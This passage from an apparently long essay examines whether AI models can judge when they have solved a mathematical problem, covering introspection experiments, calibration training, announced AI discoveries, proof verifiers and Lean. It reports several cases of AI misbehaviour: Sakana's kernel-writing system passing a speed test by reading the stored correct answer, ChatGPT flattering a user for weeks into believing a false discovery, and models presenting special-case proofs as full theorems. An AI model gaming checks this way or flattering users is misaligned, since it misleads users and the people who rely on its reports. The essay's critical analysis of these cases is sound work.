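A model needs some access to an internal signal to report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access. Lindsey recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When the injection had the right strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. The models reported the injection before the concept had affected their text, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and adds that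 other details in the reports may be invented.

Training may bring out much more of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites Rivera and Africa, who used light additional training to raise the detection rate for such injections to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. But a plausible mistake in a proof may produce entirely ordinary activity, unlike a planted concept, which is an unusual disturbance.

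Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing a model checking its own work. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply, and the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests the model compared its reply with its earlier internal state. Such a check could catch a slip, but it would probably miss an error that followed from a mistaken plan.

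### What the usual reward favours

Whether a model expresses any doubt it has also depends on what its training rewards. The reasoning is the same as for the scoring of First Proof's third batch. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a claim never scores worse than an abstention, however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to explain why models guess. If an error instead loses $k$ points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$. That threshold is 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. A penalty can help only to the extent that the model can estimate its chance of being right on each problem.

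The simple reward also gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the score. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with a reward for right answers and none for calibration. Its accuracy on new maths problems rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, while its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Its calibration error after training was 0.211, exactly its error rate, which is the result a model gets by stating about 100% confidence every time.

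### A reward for honest numbers

Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that subtracts the squared error in confidence from the mark for correctness. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is $z - (q-z)^2$. When the true chance of being right is $p$, the squared error averages $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the Brier score, so the average reward is

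$$p - \left[(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward for any other $q$. The average reward is therefore highest, at $p^2$, when the model states its true chance of being right. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01 if it states 10%, and −0.63 if it states 90%.

Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does better by finding answers more likely to be right. If the reward were for calibration alone, a model could get the highest possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

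If abstaining earns zero, this reward never favours it, since $p^2$ can't be negative. The reward encourages the model to give its best guess and state its confidence honestly. That works for a quiz, but someone still has to decide what to do with a fifty-page proof that the model gives a 3% chance of being correct. A developer who wanted the model to withhold such proofs would need to add another penalty.

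Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested this reward, known as RLCR, on Qwen3-8B. They also tested DCPO, a method by Ma and colleagues (2026) in which the reward for correctness affects only how the model solves the problem, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence it states. Wang and colleagues trained the models on maths and tested them on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. CalibSFT is an extra stage they added before the main training.

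| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Right answers only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

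Calibration rewards cut calibration error on maths by more than half without reducing accuracy, and they also improved discrimination. On other questions, calibration error fell by about a third, and discrimination improved by only two or three hundredths.

### Why a model may not learn to state low numbers

The reward is highest for honest numbers, but training may not lead the model to them. Wang and colleagues found that before this training, three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens the better of the responses a model happens to produce, so a number it hardly ever states gets little chance to prove its worth. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that value, and $J$ the average over all values. In a simplified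 version of the training, the push towards value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose that stating 20% confidence on a hard problem would earn a reward 0.5 above the model's average. If the model states 20% once in ten attempts, training's push toward that answer averages 0.05 per attempt. If it does so once in a thousand, the push averages 0.0005, a hundred times weaker.

After training with RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder set, than on MATH problems, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model was better calibrated overall, but its confidence still responded weakly to difficulty, much like that of released models on quizzes. Wang and colleagues write that the reward mostly moved probability between a few favoured values. However, their average AUROC on maths rose from 0.72 to 0.82, which suggests the method worked better than that account implies.

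CalibSFT first trains the model to use the whole range of confidence levels. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a confidence target. The target was halfway between the share of the 50 answers that were right and the answer's own mark, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. For a question the model solved 20% of the time, a right answer got a target of 60% and a wrong one 10%. They then balanced the examples so that every target value appeared equally often, and trained the model to write those values. The model learned reasoning only from the right answers.

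With this preparation, DCPO's calibration error on MinervaMath fell from 0.29 to 0.09, and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76. On the 2026 AIME, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.11. So some of the gains carry over to harder problems, at least within competition and textbook maths.

### Gains outside the training problems

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues instead had the model state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. Training pushes the first number towards the share of attempts at that question that succeed, and the second towards full confidence if the particular answer was right and zero if it was wrong. The table shows the second number for the 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained only on maths. The last column gives the Brier score the model would have had if it had always stated its own accuracy on that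 test.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Brier score after | Always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

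Calibration improved on every test, but the remaining error was larger on the harder ones. On GPQA the model became much less overconfident but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA its average confidence seems to have fallen from about 77% to about 35%, which is still seven times its success rate. The maths result is slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose which saved version of the model to report partly by its scores on those same problems.

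A larger model did better in some respects. After CALIBER, a 30-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.73 on GPQA, but its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.40. These tests differ from the training problems in subject as well as difficulty, so the change of subject may explain part of the shortfall.

Calibration error alone would have hidden another failure. When the researchers trained the larger model to give only a confidence before answering, its calibration error on new maths problems was 0.023, about as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. The model had learned its average success rate and gave roughly that figure for every problem. Hathidara's household agents had also learned mostly how often they failed.

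Seeing the finished work moved the smaller CALIBER model's confidence slightly in the right direction. On the three tests outside maths, its confidence rose on average by 5 points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Both research teams trained on questions whose answers a program could mark automatically, and neither tested open problems, where success rates can be as low as SimpleQA's. To train on research mathematics, they would need every attempt marked right or wrong, including the many failures. If the proofs were written in Lean, a program could easily check whether they were valid, but a model trained this way could still learn to be confident about a valid proof of the wrong statement.

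## Announced discoveries and what became of them

During training, a program can check thousands of attempts against known answers, but when a company or a user announces a discovery, outsiders have to check it, often without a known answer. Eight such announcements from 2025 and 2026 had very different outcomes. In most cases, a person or a company made the claim, and nobody published what the model had said about its own answer, so the announcements are better evidence of how mistaken claims get made public, and who catches them, than of how well a model judges itself.

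### Two announcements about Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the solutions already existed, and GPT-5 had only located them. Weil deleted the post. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős database, explained on X that "open" in the database meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution.

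Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had copied answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. That seems too harsh. It is useful to find a paper that the keeper of a specialist database has missed, and the word "unsolved" came from Weil's post. The mathematics was sound. The claim was wrong only about novelty, and a mathematician who knew the database could see that almost at once.

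Seven months later OpenAI made another announcement about an Erdős problem, and this one was correct. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. If the points form a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

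This time OpenAI brought in outside mathematicians to check the proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine of them verified it. Bloom co-wrote the paper describing their verification, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification*. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also calls the result correct, and reports that mathematicians were now arguing about who should check such proofs and who should get credit for the ideas.

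The disproof was one success from a larger set of attempts. OpenAI, quoted in eWeek, said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and that "in this case" the model produced a proof.

### A short counterexample and a very long proof

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn $n$ numbers into $n$ numbers by polynomial formulas. For a map $F$ with components $F_1, \dots, F_n$, the conjecture says that

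$$\text{if } \det\left(\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}\right) \text{ is a nonzero constant, then } F \text{ has a polynomial inverse.}$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never flattens anything locally. According to the conjecture, some other polynomial map then undoes the original map everywhere.

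A single map refutes the conjecture if it has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, because such a map has no inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is therefore false in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

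Ordinary algebra software can check such a counterexample by computing one determinant and making two substitutions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The model's confidence hardly matters for a claim of this kind, because a user could quickly check and discard even a hundred wrong counterexamples.

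The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note in which he said he believed he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof". Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, remarked that the word "believe" was significant, though less so than it would have been a few years earlier.

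There was good reason to doubt the claim, since people announce proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). There was also no paper to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

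The check took about a day. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had examined it.
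- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent programs, written in different languages, checked the proof file and accepted it.

One of these programs was con-leche, which Joachim Breitner had just finished. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as a formally verified proof checker, built after a series of bugs in Lean and other checkers made people nervous about relying on any single one. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the code also proves a generalisation to a family of related functions.

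This success is weak evidence about whether Claude knows when it has solved something. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, but had guided the work for months, starting from a simpler mathematical setting and using expert judgement to decide which ideas to pursue. That work presumably also produced many ideas that failed, and nobody has published how confident Claude was about those.

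On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without a formal version. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. The other proof announced that day came with a formal version and held up.

### Speed-ups that came from the test

A computer check can catch only the errors it tests for. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Faster kernels would make AI training cheaper, so programmers tried Sakana's immediately.

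One user found that a supposedly much faster kernel was about three times slower. Another noticed that a kernel seemed to be reading the correct result from memory, where the test had left it after calculating it for comparison. A kernel that did little or no work could therefore pass the accuracy check in almost no time. As TechCrunch reported in *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), the company admitted that its system had found a way around the check, apologised, and promised to revise its paper.

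The system generated many kernels and kept the ones with the best scores. This makes a flaw in the test much more harmful, even if few kernels exploit it. Suppose 990 of 1,000 kernels are legitimate and run up to twice as fast as the standard version, while the other ten exploit the flaw and appear to run a hundred times as fast. Those ten are only 1% of the kernels, but they take the top ten places, so a company that announced its ten best results would announce only errors.

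A model could be perfectly calibrated about passing this test and still be wrong about every kernel it rated highest. People had better evidence. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which should have made the company stop and think.

### A disputed enzyme system

Biological discoveries take longer to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence against viruses that biologists adapted to edit genes. Such a search can show that a group of genes looks like a known system, but laboratory work has to establish what the genes do. In early October the new system's function was still unknown.

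The public dispute was about novelty. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic's account understated how much people had steered the search. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

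If Mestre is right about the overlap, the finding is more believable, because two groups would have reached it. But the overlap would weaken the claim that Claude found something nobody knew, and perhaps the claim that Claude led the discovery. A literature search settled the Erdős case but could not have settled this one, because the earlier work was unpublished. The announcement also doesn't make clear how much the human researchers narrowed the search before the agents started. The claim has not been refuted or fully confirmed.

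### Three weeks with a chatbot

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, dealt with the model directly, without the experts or company involved in the earlier cases. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, according to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman's New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and that it could break the encryption that protects the internet. He wrote to experts and government agencies to warn them.

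Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, and it kept reassuring him. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. When he told ChatGPT about this estimate, it conceded that the discovery was not real.

The fifty reassurances gave little more evidence than one would have, because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, and this conversation was full of ChatGPT's earlier praise. Gemini did better partly because it started in a new conversation. When Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both models answered much as ChatGPT had. Asking in a new conversation therefore gives a better second opinion than asking again in the old one, even with the same model.

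Of the eight cases, this one has by far the fullest record of what a model said about whether a problem was solved, and the model was badly wrong. Journalists picked the case because it was extreme. Brooks has since helped to run a support group for people with similar experiences. But the group's membership is no guide to how often chatbots mislead people about mathematics, because users who got a sensible answer had no reason to join.

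### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 comes closest to a sample large enough to count. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups, one for each problem. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt, and the model used on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode.

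Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number roughly 234, or about 6% of the problems the model tried.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal in research mathematics, and human authors do often fix gaps after posting a paper.

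About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. This is what one would expect if formal checking works, though three linked failures are too few to prove it. The 45% figure also overstates the code's coverage. Xena points out that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't even state the paper's main result, and adds that OpenAI had never said it did.

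Many of the other manuscripts depend on one another, which makes an undetected error more serious. The proof that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either as of 10 October. Later results can also support earlier ones. One manuscript proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a stronger result, so two separate formal proofs now support the earlier claim.

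By 12 November the number of withdrawals was still three, so the release has held up well so far. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures, but noted that for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the checks needed to rely on the Lean code.

### Why the cases don't give an error rate

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 published manuscripts, or 0.4%, within five weeks. The share of its model's claimed solutions that were wrong could be very different, because most of the model's attempts never became public.

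The model tried about 3,628 problems for which OpenAI released nothing. On some it may have admitted failure. On others it may have announced a solution that OpenAI, or another copy of the model, then found to be wrong. Suppose it made $c$ such false claims, one per problem, and that everything OpenAI did release is correct. Then

$$\text{share of claimed solutions that were wrong} = \frac{c}{372 + c}$$

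If the model admitted failure every time it failed, $c$ and the error rate are both zero. If it made 372 false claims, half its claims were wrong. If it claimed to have solved every problem, the error rate is 91%. The same 722 manuscripts would have appeared in all three cases, so a reader could not tell a model with excellent judgement from one that always claims success and has its output screened by a good filter. In the trial by Feng and colleagues, most of the proofs that passed the filter were still wrong when experts graded them.

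OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 4,000. Two months earlier, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported what the ten successes had cost to find, but Willison (2026) noted at the time that it did not say how many other problems had cost as much without yielding a result. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour from a mathematician's blog that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. This is only a rumour, but the announcement would have been the same whether the team had tried ten problems or 500.

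Even a full count of attempts gives only a base rate, which depends on the problems chosen. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% rate in the October release with the 45% rate OpenAI had announced earlier.

Readers also take time to find errors. About 400 of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code. If one in twenty of those contained a fatal mistake, there would be about 20 flawed manuscripts, and three withdrawals would mean that readers had found 15% of them so far. Specialists will read the famous results first and may never read some of the others. The same problem occurs in human mathematics, where Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890.

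The eight cases here can't give an error rate, because some are famous for succeeding and others for failing. Failures become news only if they are embarrassing or strange. Ordinary successes, such as a chatbot telling someone their theory is wrong or a coding system producing a modest but real speed-up, rarely make the news.

OpenAI could get much closer to measuring whether its model knows when it has solved a problem, using records it may already have. For each of the 4,000 problems, it would need to publish whether the model claimed a solution before anyone checked it, and with what confidence. Experts could then grade a random sample of those claims, including the ones OpenAI discarded.

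## How people and second checkers judge a claimed solution

Most people who receive a claimed solution have no expert to grade it, so they read the answer and decide how much to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this. Participants read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did.

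Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers' estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, but models often leave this doubt out, as they did in the portrait study. Readers may also take the satisfaction of following a clear explanation as evidence for its conclusion, much as in insight misattribution, though the experiment did not test this.

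Experts can check the argument itself, but that takes time, and until they have done it they too rely on indirect signs. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a result about how quickly the chance of winning a quantum game falls when players play many copies at once, and left a stronger version open. OpenAI later announced a proof of the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen had not yet worked through the proof and expected to need some time to digest it, but presumed it was correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all". That is a far better reason to believe a proof than its length or tone.

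Yuen's problem was one of the ten whose solutions OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reviews of those results, collected by their own project. They found no confirmed serious error in any main result, but the reviews differed in depth and three of the ten results had only one review. One reviewer of a geometry proof asked for minor revisions, while another found its hardest passages too compressed to check completely and asked for major revisions.

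One review of the quantum result reported an error that did not exist. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol marked a formula as the chance of losing. The software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned the formula into the chance of winning. The reviewer correctly objected to the altered statement, but OpenAI had never made it. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the project withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page. A checker can therefore reject a right solution as well as accept a wrong one, and the value of a check depends on how often each error happens.

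### How much a check adds

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and solves 100 of them, a base rate of 10%. It claims success on 95% of the problems it solved and on 30% of those it failed. The table shows what happens when a strict or a lenient checker reviews these claims. Both checkers pass 95% of the right claims, but the strict one passes 5% of the wrong claims and the lenient one passes 50%.

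| | Right | Wrong | Chance that a solution is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Claimed solutions | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| Claims that pass the strict check | 90 | 14 | 87% |
| Claims that pass the lenient check | 90 | 135 | 40% |

The same calculation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of right solutions for each wrong one:

$$\text{odds after the check} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.95}{0.30} \times \frac{\text{share of right claims that pass}}{\text{share of wrong claims that pass}}$$

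The check contributes only the last fraction, which is 19 for the strict check and 1.9 for the lenient one. Both checks approve nearly every right solution, but the lenient one approves more wrong solutions. A user who tried them only on right solutions would see no difference between them.

Even the strict check is unreliable when the model rarely succeeds. If the model solved 1% of the problems instead of 10%, and nothing else changed, a claim that passed the strict check would be right only 38% of the time. So even if a checker works well on coursework and has the same error rates on open problems, most of the proofs it accepts on open problems can be wrong.

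### Model graders compared with people

Real model graders can be more lenient than the lenient check. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Forty-eight people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

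Several of the model graders gave scores that were too high. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated average scores by up to 0.18, DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max by up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. People gave a passing score of at least 0.9 to 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama passed 90.2%. Even if Llama passed every proof that people passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of the proofs they failed.

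The value of a pass from such a grader also depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote acceptable proofs for all the problems on differential equations but only 27% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. If a grader passes every acceptable proof and 70% of the unacceptable ones, a pass raises the chance that one of Sonnet's combinatorics proofs is acceptable from 27% to only about 35%.

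These graders date from 2025, and newer models may be stricter. But Gonzalez and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which automated graders relied on style and favoured authoritative writing. If those findings hold, model graders have a similar weakness to the human readers who trusted longer explanations, and would be most likely to miss an error in a well-written proof.

### A verifier with no known false acceptances

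An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, got much better results from a checker designed for research proofs. Their system, QED, uses some copies of a model to write a proof and others to check it. The checkers see the problem and the finished proof but not the reasoning behind it. Seven experts or groups of experts supplied 18 research projects, and QED solved five of them. Across all 18, a verifier running GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts accepted all 17.

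Seventeen proofs is a small sample. If one in six of the verifier's acceptances were wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The proofs are also probably not independent, since QED solved only five projects and several proofs must have concerned the same one.

The result is more impressive if nearly all of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, because the verifier would then have passed none of almost 200 wrong proofs, making it stricter than the strict check in the example. But the experts reviewed only the accepted proofs, so nobody knows how many correct ones the verifier rejected. A high rate of false rejection would matter a lot to a mathematician who wanted the problem solved, though little to a reader deciding whether to trust an accepted proof.

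QED is designed to address errors that An and colleagues had seen models make. Models sometimes strengthened an assumption or proved a special case and presented the result as the original theorem, so the verifier compares the statement proved with the problem word by word. Models also invented or misquoted earlier results, so the verifier looks up every citation. They hurried over the hardest steps, much as the AI solutions in First Proof did, so QED makes the author mark these steps and write them out in full, and the verifier rejects vague words there, such as "clearly". Only a proof that passes the checks on its statement, citations and structure goes on to a line-by-line review.

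To test some of these rules, the researchers removed them on two probability problems. Without the requirement to mark hard steps, the model proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. These tests were too small to show how much each rule contributes, but they suggest that specific instructions can help a checker, as the bug-hunting prompt seemed to do for two of the three coding models.

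### Checkers that repeat the author's mistakes

A model that has learned a false version of a theorem may use it in a proof and then accept it when reviewing the proof. A second check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the invented example, a claim that passes the lenient check is right 40% of the time. Passing a second lenient check with independent errors would raise that to 56%, but passing one that accepted exactly the same wrong claims would leave it at 40%.

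An and colleagues saw this problem in their early attempts, when they used separate calls to the same model to write and check proofs. The checker often missed subtle flaws, which they blamed on its tendency to reason in the same way as the writer. Yet GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the 214 proofs in their later test. A model can evidently check its own proofs well, at least when the checker has detailed instructions and can't see the writer's reasoning.

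ProofCouncil, which later got nine problems right in First Proof's third batch, provides a closer look at shared errors. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system in which GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another copy of the model criticises it over many rounds. The critic remembers the earlier rounds, so the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds. A fresh critic must also approve the proof before the system presents it as a solution.

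On one problem in First Proof's second batch, the critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted the draft seven times, while a fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. Both critics were copies of the same model, so the difference came from what they had already read. Long exposure to an argument seems to make a model more likely to accept it, as in Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT.

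A fresh start did not prevent every error. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim the cited papers did not support, and the referees rejected it. When the researchers showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, it described the passage as weak but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions when it also saw a correct human solution, and after reading the referees' reports it agreed that the central claim had no proof. The model could apparently recognise the gap with help, though it may have been deferring to the referees. On a third problem, the critic made the opposite mistake and in every round rejected a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions.

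Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and received 21 expert reviews. None of the reviewers found that a claimed solution was mathematically false. That is encouraging, but most of the 21 outputs were not complete solutions:

| Expert's assessment | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not yet fully checked | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
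| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem | 2 |

If only the complete, promising and easier-problem outputs claimed to be solutions, the experts assessed nine claims, two of which answered the wrong question. A critic that reads the question the same way as the solution's author is unlikely to catch this kind of error. A checker built on another company's model might read it differently, but different models can also make the same mistake, as they did on some IMProofBench problems.

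### What Lean guarantees

A formal proof removes most of the need to trust a model's judgement of the argument. Lean checks such a proof with a kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, how confident the author was, or how persuasive the text is.

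The guarantee covers one formal statement. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guarantee doesn't cover whether that statement captures the intended problem or whether the result is new.

Software bugs are a smaller worry. Xena mentions a bug in Lean that could have made it accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another, which was outside the kernel and has since been fixed. A user could detect it by listing the axioms a proof relied on. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) notes that users can also export a proof and check it with independent programs, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis.

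A mistake in the statement is harder to detect automatically. Suppose someone wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, and writes instead:

$$\text{there are infinitely many pairs of primes } (p, q) \text{ with } \lvert p - q \rvert \le 2$$

This version doesn't require $p$ and $q$ to be different. Every prime pairs with itself, so the statement follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open.

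In the invented example, suppose that 27 of the model's 270 wrong claims are sound proofs of a different statement, and that these and all 95 right claims come with formal proofs. Lean would accept them all and reject the other 243 wrong claims. About 78% of the accepted claims would be right, a smaller share than after the strict check, which let through fewer wrong claims in total.

A person can check a formal statement without reading the proof, but has to read every definition the statement uses. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already examined the statement in Lean's library. It takes more work when a model writes its own definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that its formal statements match the originals.

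Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing the formal statement, the theorem in the published paper, and the achievement advertised in the announcement. The formal statement can be narrower than the theorem. According to a passage from Xena that theHigherGeometer quotes, one of OpenAI's October papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. The corollary is impressive in itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

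### The dispute over Connes' rigidity conjecture

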